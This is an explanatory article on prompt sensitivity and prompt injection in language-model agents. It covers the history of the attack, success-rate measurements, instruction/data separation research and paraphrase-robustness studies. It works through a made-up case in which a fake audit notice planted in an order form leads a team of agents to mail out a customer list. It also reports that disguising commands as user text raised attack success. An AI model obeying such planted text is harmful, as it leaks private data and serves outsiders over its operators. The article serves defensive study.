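# Prompt sensitivity and prompt injection in language-model agents and agent teams

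## How text steers an agent, and how an attacker can use the same route

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, chooses actions as well as words. It may search the web, read and send e-mail, query a database or run code. Its behavior depends largely on the text it reads while running, which includes a description of its job, some rules, a user's request and whatever its tools return. This makes agents easy to adapt, but it also creates two weaknesses. The first is prompt sensitivity, which means that a harmless change of wording can change what an agent does. The second is prompt injection, in which someone with no right to give the agent orders places one in a web page, e-mail or database record, and the agent later reads and follows it.

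### What an agent reads

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a program that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People have used the word for many things, but engineers now mostly mean something like this. A tool here is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request. The model only produces text. The software around it recognises some of that text as a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to give it), runs the tool, and adds the result to what the model reads next. Willison does not require a user to set the goal, because in some systems another model sets it.

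*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks the loop into steps. The agent receives the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. Some agents then fetch passages from a reference database. The model may write out its reasoning before it produces a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the cycle starts again with this longer text.

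That growing text is the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output. When an agent works in a team, its context holds the system prompt, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, memory (the record of previous steps, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions) and messages from other agents. Unlike a conventional program, which takes different inputs through separate channels, an agent receives all of these as one sequence of text, with markers between the parts.

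The parts deserve very different degrees of trust. Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent's operator does not fully control the environment the tools access. They call reference databases and training data partially trusted because most researchers assume these are clean, but some have built attacks that assume otherwise. Their scheme has no separate class for messages from other agents. This matters for teams because such a message is only as trustworthy as what the sending agent read before writing it.

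### Training, program code and runtime steering

Suppose a company wants its agent never to send customer data outside the firm. It has three quite different ways to bring this about.

One option is to train the model, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until it tends to behave as the training examples do. The model then keeps that tendency wherever it is used, without a reminder in the prompt. But training requires examples, computing time and access to the weights, and it doesn't guarantee the behavior.

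Developers can write program code around the model. For example, a mail function can reject every address that isn't on a fixed list, whatever the model outputs. But somebody has to foresee the case and express it in terms a program can test. That is easy for a rule like "only these forty addresses" but not for one like "be tactful with customers who have complained before".

A developer can also write the rule as a sentence in the system prompt. This is runtime steering, which means setting a model's behaviour through text it reads while it runs, without changing its weights or the surrounding code. Developers can often choose between this and other methods, such as training. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) mention two early ways of getting a model to use tools. Toolformer learned in training which tool to call and when, while ReAct relied on prompting.

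Runtime steering is attractive because it is fast. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, Willison describes a translation application made entirely of one English sentence placed before whatever the user types. Changing that sentence makes the same model process claims or proofread text within minutes, with no retraining and often no programmer. Adding a rule takes one line of text. Teams of agents also use runtime steering to delegate work. An orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task, writes each sub-agent's assignment while the system is running, for a job that nobody had in mind when the software was built.

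The company's instructions forbid the agent to send customer data, but nothing checks the finished tool call against that rule. The model processes the rule along with all the other text in its context, and the rule only makes some outputs more likely and others less so. If the agent also has a mail tool that accepts any address, the rule holds only as long as the model gives it more weight than the rest of what it has read, including text from strangers. Greshake and colleagues trace this vulnerability to the flexibility of models that take on new functions through plain-language instructions. Such models will sometimes follow an attacker's plain-language instructions too, whereas attacks on older machine-learning systems typically needed elaborate optimisation.

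### A team of three

For example, an online furniture shop might use a team of three agents. The orchestrator takes requests from the shop's staff and delegates the parts of each request to the other two agents. The database agent's only tool reads customer and order records, and the messaging agent's only tool sends e-mail.

An employee asks the team to tell every customer with a late order the new delivery date. The orchestrator reads this alongside its system prompt and writes an assignment for the database agent: find the late orders and report names, e-mail addresses, new dates and any delivery remarks. The database agent runs a query, gets twelve rows back and writes them up in a message to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes to the messaging agent, listing the twelve recipients with their dates and asking for a polite tone. The messaging agent sends the twelve e-mails, and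 the orchestrator tells the employee that the job is finished. The e-mails go only to customers because the orchestrator interpreted the request that way, not because any code restricts the recipients.

Suppose the same request is made a week later. The shop's order form has a free-text box for delivery remarks, where people write things like "ring twice". An outsider has placed an order and filled the box with a fake internal notice requiring that a copy of the whole list of late customers also be sent to a certain address for auditing. The outsider needed no password and had no contact with any of the agents. The order runs late, so the database agent retrieves its row along with those of the other late orders.

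The database agent cannot send e-mail, so it cannot carry out the instruction itself, but it can pass it on to the orchestrator. It may copy the remark word for word or summarise it, in which case the orchestrator reads in its own sub-agent's words that the audit address requires a copy. If the orchestrator treats this as part of the job, it adds a thirteenth recipient. The messaging agent's job is to carry out the orchestrator's assignments, and this one looks ordinary, so it sends thirteen e-mails, the last of which contains the customer list.

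Every tool did only what its permissions allowed. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. None of the shop's three agents has all three through its own tools, but the team as a whole does.

The attack can also fail at several points. The database agent might leave the remark out, or the orchestrator might ignore it or show it to the employee. A list of permitted addresses in the mail tool's code would block the thirteenth message even if every model had followed the instruction. Experiments can measure how often models stop such an instruction and how much that rate depends on the attacker's persistence.

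### Accident, attack and jailbreak

The shop's team can go wrong even when no outsider interferes. Suppose a developer tidies the orchestrator's system prompt, turning a paragraph into a list and "customers whose orders are late" into "customers with late orders". The orchestrator then starts asking for confirmation before each message, or stops requesting the delivery remarks. Prompt sensitivity is a change in behaviour caused by new wording or formatting that leaves the prompt's meaning the same.

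Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent obeys text from someone who has no authority to instruct it. Prompt sensitivity and prompt injection have the same source: wording determines the agent's behaviour, and nothing outside the model constrains it. But they call for different kinds of evidence. Without an adversary, it makes sense to measure an agent's average performance over many reasonable wordings. An attacker looks for the one wording that works, so a good average is weak evidence that the agent can resist attack.

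In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application's input field. The attacker may be allowed to use the application without having the authority to replace the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the agent retrieves content that contains the text, as in the order form, and the victim is usually the user or the operator. According to Greshake and colleagues, an attacker can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository for a search to fetch, e-mail it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting it. They also found that instructions on a web page affected Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser, even when the human reader could not see them. Among 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, Wang and colleagues count 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect.

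Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreaking user tries to get a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional scene. No third party's text is involved. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak makes a malicious request look benign, while an injection makes user input look like a system-level instruction. Willison (2024) wrote a post objecting to the confusion between the two terms. His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether the application joins trusted and untrusted text. If it doesn't, there is no prompt injection.

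Not everyone defines prompt injection this narrowly. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two reference catalogues of security threats, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection because both techniques manipulate a model through crafted input. The narrower usage is more helpful for agents, because a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still forward a customer list, which is an ordinary request. A product advertised as "prompt injection protection" but tested only against jailbreaks does not address the furniture shop's problem.

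### How the attack got its name

In *5 Years of Defending AI*, the security firm Preamble says it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the flaw had a settled name, and designed a remedy that would mark text as trusted or untrusted. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) later acknowledged this as the first use of the term.

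The name "prompt injection" caught on four months later. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when prompted to translate a text, would drop the task and output a phrase of an attacker's choosing if the text contained an instruction to do so. Adding a warning about such tricks to the prompt did not help. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and named it after SQL injection, an old attack on programs that build database commands by joining their own text to a user's input. A user who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers have a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note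 to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) tested the trick experimentally. It distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model output a chosen text instead of doing its task, from prompt leaking, where the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. The attacker was the user, as in Goodside's set-up.

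Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger. Their demonstrations worked against Bing's chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also observed that an attacker may not have to script the attack in detail, because a model given only a goal could fill in steps such as follow-up searches by itself. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

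### Counting attacks and completed work

Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Perez and Ribeiro's results are far too old to describe current models, but they show that an attack success rate applies only to a particular attack, aim and system. Across 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, their strongest goal-hijacking configuration for the main target phrase, a hateful one, succeeded 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 version tested, and 13.8% of the time against the small text-ada-001. With a harmless target phrase, the rate against text-davinci-002 rose to 70%. For prompt leaking, a plain request to print the instructions worked in 2.9% of attempts, while a request to spell-check them worked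 in 23.6%. Prompt sensitivity therefore affects attackers too, and they can exploit it by trying another wording.

It also describes only one attempt, while an attacker may make many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of letting at least one of a hundred through. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are seldom independent and a defender who notices the first dozen can intervene. Still, the effect of repeated attempts is a fair part of why Willison regards a 99% fix as a failure in security.

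The other measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without a defence. Evaluations need to report it alongside the attack success rate because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Less extreme defences also commonly reduce utility while blocking attacks. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the content an agent retrieves, and few of the benchmark tasks depend on that content. The furniture shop could protect itself by having the database agent drop every delivery remark. That would stop the outsider's notice from reaching the orchestrator, but it would also stop a deaf customer's request that the driver not rely on the doorbell.

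## Why language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A conventional program would have stored the fake audit notice in the furniture shop's order form, perhaps printed it on a delivery label, and never acted on it. Language models do not reliably treat such text as data. A September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, still describes the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text as a basic weakness of current models. The weakness comes partly from how a model takes in text and partly from what its developers train it to do.

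### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. A standard model has one embedding per token, so "send" enters the network as the same numbers whether the developer wrote it in the system prompt or a stranger typed it into an order form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses the notation F(p‖d) for a model F evaluating a prompt p with the data d appended.

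Instructions and data also share most of their words. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts appeared in the messages.

The network then mixes the tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at one position with a weighted sum of information from the positions the model can see. At the position where the model is about to choose its next output, the sum has two parts:

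update = Σ (weight × value) over trusted positions + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted positions

An agent that ignored untrusted text could not summarise a web page or report the twelve late orders. The text has to influence the output, and the model processes it in the same calculation as the system prompt.

Training also helps explain why models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Developers reward a model for following instructions, which can appear anywhere in a chatbot's input. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lack of separation partly to this training. Steering a model at runtime depends on the same learned habit of following instructions. Developers can train the model to rank instructions by source, but this only adds a second learned habit to the first.

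### What a parameterised query does

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, exploits how a database parses commands. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by surname and builds the command by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. The database receives a single string and parses it, sorting the characters into keywords, names and values according to a fixed grammar. If the customer types a quotation mark, the value ends there, and the database parses the rest of the "surname" as more of the command.

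A parameterised query has a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command and determines which operation it will perform before it fills the placeholder, which can only hold a value. If a customer types a database command into the box, the database searches for that text as a surname.

Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where the system's, the user's or a tool's text begins, but no parser acts on these markers. Each marker is a token with its own embedding, like any other, and the model has learned from examples that it should usually not obey text that follows a tool marker. Applications can prevent exact forgeries by stopping outsiders from inserting the reserved tokens, but the model can still disregard a genuine marker. A token's position doesn't solve the problem either, because it encodes where the token is in the prompt, not who wrote it.

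In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that a model has no inherent categories of data and instruction and only ever predicts the "next token". Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary software of this kind can be repaired, but David C expects the risk in a language model to remain, so designers have to limit what a confused model can do. He fears that companies will otherwise repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after many websites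 had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection.

### Measuring the separation

To study the problem without involving an attacker, Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short unrelated request *x*, the probe. They then compare what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits among the instructions:

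separation(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how different two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero because it behaves the same whether text is given as an instruction or as data. A model that never executes anything in the data should score high.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because the set of possible outputs is far too large. The practical version uses a witness, a word that almost certainly appears if the model executes the probe and almost certainly doesn't if the model only processes the probe as data. In one example, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch. The passage ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". A model that answers only "negative" has treated the request as data. Several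 models answered "negative" and added that a group of crows is called a murder.

The separation score is based on the probes that a model executes when they appear in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model does not execute when they appear in the data. Suppose a model executes 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. A second score, the share of all probes that the model executes in the instructions, is 80% here and shows whether the model can follow the probes at all.

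The test set has 9,160 items. For the models below, "plain" means the system prompt held the instructions and the user's message held the data. "Best prompt" adds the most effective explanation of which part is instructions and which is data, and "fine-tuned" means the model was trained further to separate the two. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Separation: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Probes followed as instructions: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
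|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | 96.6 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

Gemma-2B scores well in the first column partly because it is a weak model that followed little more than a third of the probes even when it was supposed to. Fine-tuning produced high separation in every model, but the models then followed fewer legitimate instructions, and Llama-2 followed very few.

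GPT-4's results suggest that the problem is not hopeless, because a better prompt raised its separation score by almost 75 points without a tradeoff. The result needs some caution, since GPT-4 had helped to generate the test items and still executed hundreds of probes in the data. The separation also depended on the wording of the prompt, so a developer who rewrites that prompt may lose some of it without noticing.

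Zverev and colleagues conjecture that larger models and more training data will not solve the problem, because the more capable model within a family often separated instructions from data less well. It may have scored worse because it was better at doing two tasks at once. However, the tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests used the user's message to stand in for data, which is a poor substitute because developers train models to obey users. The scores show that the weakness existed even without an attacker, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed against 2026 agents.

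### How models represent who is speaking

A model might misidentify the source of a text, or it might identify the source correctly and still follow the instructions in the text. Outputs alone cannot show which happened, so some researchers examine the numbers inside the network.

One explanation, which Wang and colleagues summarise from earlier work, is that injected text draws attention weight away from the system prompt. This fits the two-part sum above, but high attention to a passage doesn't show that the model is following instructions in it, because the model also needs to attend to a passage to summarise it accurately.

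Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested more directly how models represent the source of text. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its public answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every marker, the probe could learn only how the markers affected the activations.

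Next they applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. When they put users' messages under the tool marker, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output, but the probes still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to "user", depending on the model, and at most 20% to "tool". The models internally represented text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was marked as tool output.

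This confusion also predicted successful attacks. The researchers placed the same command to leak a file in web pages, surrounded by 212 different framings, some of which declared that the user had written it. They ran 1,000 attempts against an agent asked to summarise the page. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command looked least like user text to the probe, and in 70% of those where it looked most like user text. In a separate attack that imitated the model's own reasoning, rephrasing the same argument in a neutral style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

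Ye and colleagues held the words constant while training their probes, which makes their design stronger than a plain comparison of instructions with data. Pant and colleagues made such a comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the statistical distance between system prompts and user messages rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. It is hard to know what that distance measures, because system prompts and user messages differ in subject and style as well as in role. The link that Ye and colleagues found between confusion and obedience in agents is still a correlation. A framing that makes a command look like the user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way, but this is less likely because the link held even among framings that declared the same role.

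### Marking data inside the network

If the trouble starts with a shared embedding, one remedy is to give each token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) produces the data embedding by dividing the numbers in the instruction embedding into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Because the rotation is fixed, it adds no parameters. The application selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, such as a file or an e-mail, and no wording in that text can change the selection.

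The researchers trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. Their comparison models had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), with little change in usefulness for most models. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. It fell only from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set of attacks, and from 45% to 36% on unfamiliar variants of those attacks.

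Two further tests help explain the gain. In the ordinary model, an internal signal for "this is an instruction" was active on 39% of the tokens in probes hidden in the data, and ASIDE reduced this to 15%. When the researchers gave those tokens their instruction embeddings back and changed nothing else, the model executed almost twice as many of the probes, which is causal evidence that the mark itself contributes to the gain.

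An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data tokens instead of rotating them. Early in the network, a classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens, but most of this advantage over an ordinary model disappeared in later layers. ISE also did not consistently improve how well the model separated instructions from data. Marking tokens at the input is evidently not enough if the distinction can fade in later layers.

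In the same experiments, a classifier could also reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in ordinary models after several layers, on prompts chosen to rule out easy word-level clues. These models seem to contain information about each token's role but don't use it consistently. ASIDE makes that information clearer and available in earlier layers. Its published tests cover single exchanges with small models, so they don't show how well the mark would work over an agent's many steps.

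### Can anyone remove the flaw?

Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that perfect prevention is impossible within the shared architecture. Their argument starts with a guessing game. Someone picks a trusted or an untrusted text with equal odds, shows a guesser one internal representation from it, and asks which kind it was. The best possible guesser errs with probability

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same representations equally often and 1 if they have none in common. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since both kinds of text contain words like "the". For deeper layers, where context has altered the representations, the paper assumes an overlap.

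The next step in the argument is that attention carries untrusted text into the model's decisions, as the two-part sum shows. The last step is that the same request can be written in endlessly many ways, while training covers only a finite number. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee that decisions such as calling a tool will stay the same however the request is worded.

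That much is sound, and it applies to almost anything that learns from examples. But the proof goes on to conclude that the property fails because nobody can certify it, which does not follow. A model might handle every rewriting correctly without anyone being able to prove it. The property is also an odd fit for prompt injection, because it requires only that decisions depend on the meaning of untrusted text and not on its encoding. An agent that forwards the customer list whenever any stranger asks, in any wording or script, satisfies it. In the paper's trial, two models refused all five attacks. Their replies changed in length and tone, which the authors concede is not strictly a violation.

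*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower theorem about wrappers that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. No such wrapper can at once be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a risk score, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If those prompts approach a prompt at exactly 0.5, continuity means the wrapper must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it is not safe.

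A proof-checking program has verified the mathematics, but it can't verify that real filters meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't cover filters that block a prompt outright, because blocking introduces a sudden jump. The basic result also shows only that a borderline prompt exists. Proving that there is a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts requires a further condition, that risk rises faster near the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues state that their results do not rule out better training, changes to the architecture, checks on the output or human review.

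Pant and colleagues likewise exempt networks that enforce a separation between instructions and data from their theorem, and they name ASIDE as an early example. That seems generous, because the exemption requires a mark that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter, whereas ASIDE rotates the embeddings once and leaves the rest to training. Some attacks still succeed against ASIDE, as one would expect if the network can ignore the mark. Decisions made by code outside the model are more clearly exempt.

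So the proofs rule out certain guarantees for certain designs, but they do not show that every model must fail or that no future architecture can succeed. David C's "good chance" and the conjecture that scale won't help are judgements from experience. They are reasonable given the record so far, but new results could overturn them.

### Instructions that an agent ought to follow

Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, a difficulty would remain, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. In such tasks, which Wang and colleagues call context-dependent, the user's request does not fully specify what to do, and the agent has to find the rest in its environment. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to set up a project according to its configuration file, or a user may want one action if a document contains a certain entry and another if it doesn't.

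Zverev and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. An e-mail assistant was told to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. One message, from a colleague named Daniel, was about a team event and asked for a confirmation in reply. The model, Phi-3-medium, sent one. This was an error because the user had asked only for a summary. If the user had said "deal with my e-mail", acting on the same request might have been right, because the user would have given the assistant more authority.

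The furniture shop faces this problem with every order. "Leave it with the neighbour" is an instruction in the data, and the customer is entitled to give it for their own parcel. The fake audit notice is in the same box and may also come from a real customer, but it is illegitimate because customers have no say over the shop's customer list. A "data" label applies equally to both remarks. To treat them differently, the system needs to know who wrote each one and what that person may decide.

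Teams of agents complicate this further. ASIDE could in principle use additional rotations for more levels of authority, although the paper leaves that to future work. But if the orchestrator has rewritten the stranger's notice as an assignment, the messaging agent would receive it correctly marked as coming from the orchestrator.

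## Experiments that change the wording of a prompt

A developer who tidies a system prompt expects the agents to behave as before. Researchers test that expectation by writing the same request in several ways, running each version on the same tasks and comparing the scores. Some experiments vary the layout, such as separators, lists and spacing, while others vary the phrasing, such as synonyms, sentence structure and tone. If the meaning stays fixed, any difference beyond ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the change in layout or phrasing.

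It can be hard to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure, and notes that whether two phrases mean the same thing often depends on context. For example, "we met at the club" and "we met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. Similarly, "e-mail the customers" and "tell the customers" mean the same thing at a shop whose agents can only send e-mail, but not at one whose agents can also phone. Layout changes mostly avoid this problem, since hardly anyone would think that replacing a line break with a semicolon changes the meaning of a question.

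### The mean and the spread

Suppose the shop tests two models on 100 requests, using five wordings of the same system prompt. These invented scores show the requests that each model handled correctly:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 68 | 70 | 4 |
| Model B | 84 | 82 | 80 | 74 | 30 | 70 | 54 |

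The spread is the highest score minus the lowest. A shop that tried only the first wording would prefer model B by 12 points, and might then lose most of its performance when someone later tidied the prompt. The mean doesn't show this risk because it is 70 for both models. However, the spread depends only on the two most extreme scores, and it can grow but never shrink as a researcher tries more wordings. Many studies therefore also report the standard deviation, which takes every score into account.

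*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early experiments by Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting alone could change a model's performance by up to 76 points on tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the effect of a typical format change.

Su and colleagues made a much smaller change, varying only the character between the solved examples in a prompt. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to mathematics, in which testers usually show the model a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. They kept the questions the same and tried 30 separators, none of them letters or digits. Scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, the researchers could put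 any of the three models at the top of the ranking. On a test of common-sense questions, the spread was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (29.1 points).

GPT-4o had an even larger spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, with a high of 78.6% for "@" and a low of 33.0% for "?". But its mean was 69.3% and its standard deviation only 8.8 points, so the question mark alone produced more than half of the variance across the 30 separators. GPT-4o was therefore fairly stable across most separators and failed badly on one, and the 45.6-point spread overstates how much a typical change of separator affects it.

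On a task that required looking up an entry in the examples, the models gave more attention to the tokens that held the answer when the prompt used a good separator. Naming the chosen separator in the prompt helped too, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU result by 14.2%.

### What stable prompts have in common

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied which prompts can be reworded without much effect on the answers. They started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. One model wrote ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered them all, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100, giving the most weight to accuracy and relevance.

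For each instruction, they calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores. Across the 12,000 instructions, the best-fitting line was

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

so an instruction whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 would have a predicted mean of about 83. The line accounted for 70% of the variance in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 95 and the eleventh scores 40. That single failure lowers the mean from 95 to 90 and raises the standard deviation from zero to about 16. When most scores are near the top of a limited scale, any occasional failure will produce this pattern, whatever caused it.

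They then compared the vocabulary of the instructions that had high, stable scores with that of the rest. The first group used more technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions about the form of the answer, such as "compare and contrast". A technical phrase like "validate function parameters" leaves less room for interpretation than "check the inputs", which could refer to the type of the data or to whether the values make sense.

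This comparison alone can't show that the words caused the stability, because technical vocabulary may be more common in tasks with well-defined answers. Xie and colleagues therefore built an agent that rewrites prompts to include both features, and tested it on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. In code generation, it reduced the variation in scores by 40.7% without lowering the mean. This is better evidence, but the rewriting can also add requirements. In one of their examples, "fix the code" becomes an instruction to debug it according to syntax standards, a narrower job than the user asked for.

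The study also measures more than sensitivity to harmless rewording. Some variants were plain paraphrases or changes of tone, but others contained typing errors, long passages of irrelevant background or deliberately vague language. A model that answers a vaguer question differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

### When a misreading carries into later actions

A chatbot that misreads a question gives one bad answer, but an agent may act on its misreading and then base its next steps on the result. Suppose the employee at the furniture shop asks about "late" orders while the database marks them as "delayed". If the database agent finds no orders marked "late" and reports an empty list, the orchestrator has nobody to write to and may tell the employee that every order is on time.

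*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mismatch in a simulated household. The agent receives an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable" and has to search the house, including drawers and cupboards, for the object. The researchers rewrote each of 226 instructions using 29 types of paraphrase, which gave 6,554 new versions. They tested prompted models of up to 24 billion parameters, and models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that developers had also trained on the household tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

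Every model's success rate fell on the paraphrased tasks, by 21% to 52% of its original value. The best of the trained models succeeded on 95.8% of the original tasks and 61.8% of the paraphrased ones. It led Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, by almost 14 percentage points on the original tasks but by less than two on the paraphrased ones.

Most of the loss came from synonyms for objects, such as "novel" for "book". Adding a word, as in "hardcover book", did little harm. Indirect requests caused a smaller loss than synonyms, but some are doubtful paraphrases. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" may be a hint to move the book, but an agent could also take it as a question.

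After training on fixed phrases, the 7-billion-parameter models could still match most synonyms to the right objects. When Kim and colleagues showed them the full list of object labels and asked which one a synonym referred to, they chose correctly almost 80% of the time. During the tasks, however, these models typically succeeded less than 20% of the time when the instruction used a synonym. The recorded actions show that trained agents often failed to pick up the target even when they could see it. They picked it up at more than 90% of the steps where it was visible and not yet taken when the instruction used the original label, but at only 20% to 56% of such steps when it used a synonym.

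Part of the difficulty is that the agent has to explore. An agent looking for a "novel" that finds a "book" can't be sure whether the next drawer contains an object labelled "novel". Kim and colleagues wrote a small program that estimates when a better match than the best so far is unlikely, then replaces the user's word with that match's label. This raised the best model's success rate on the paraphrased tasks from 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining.

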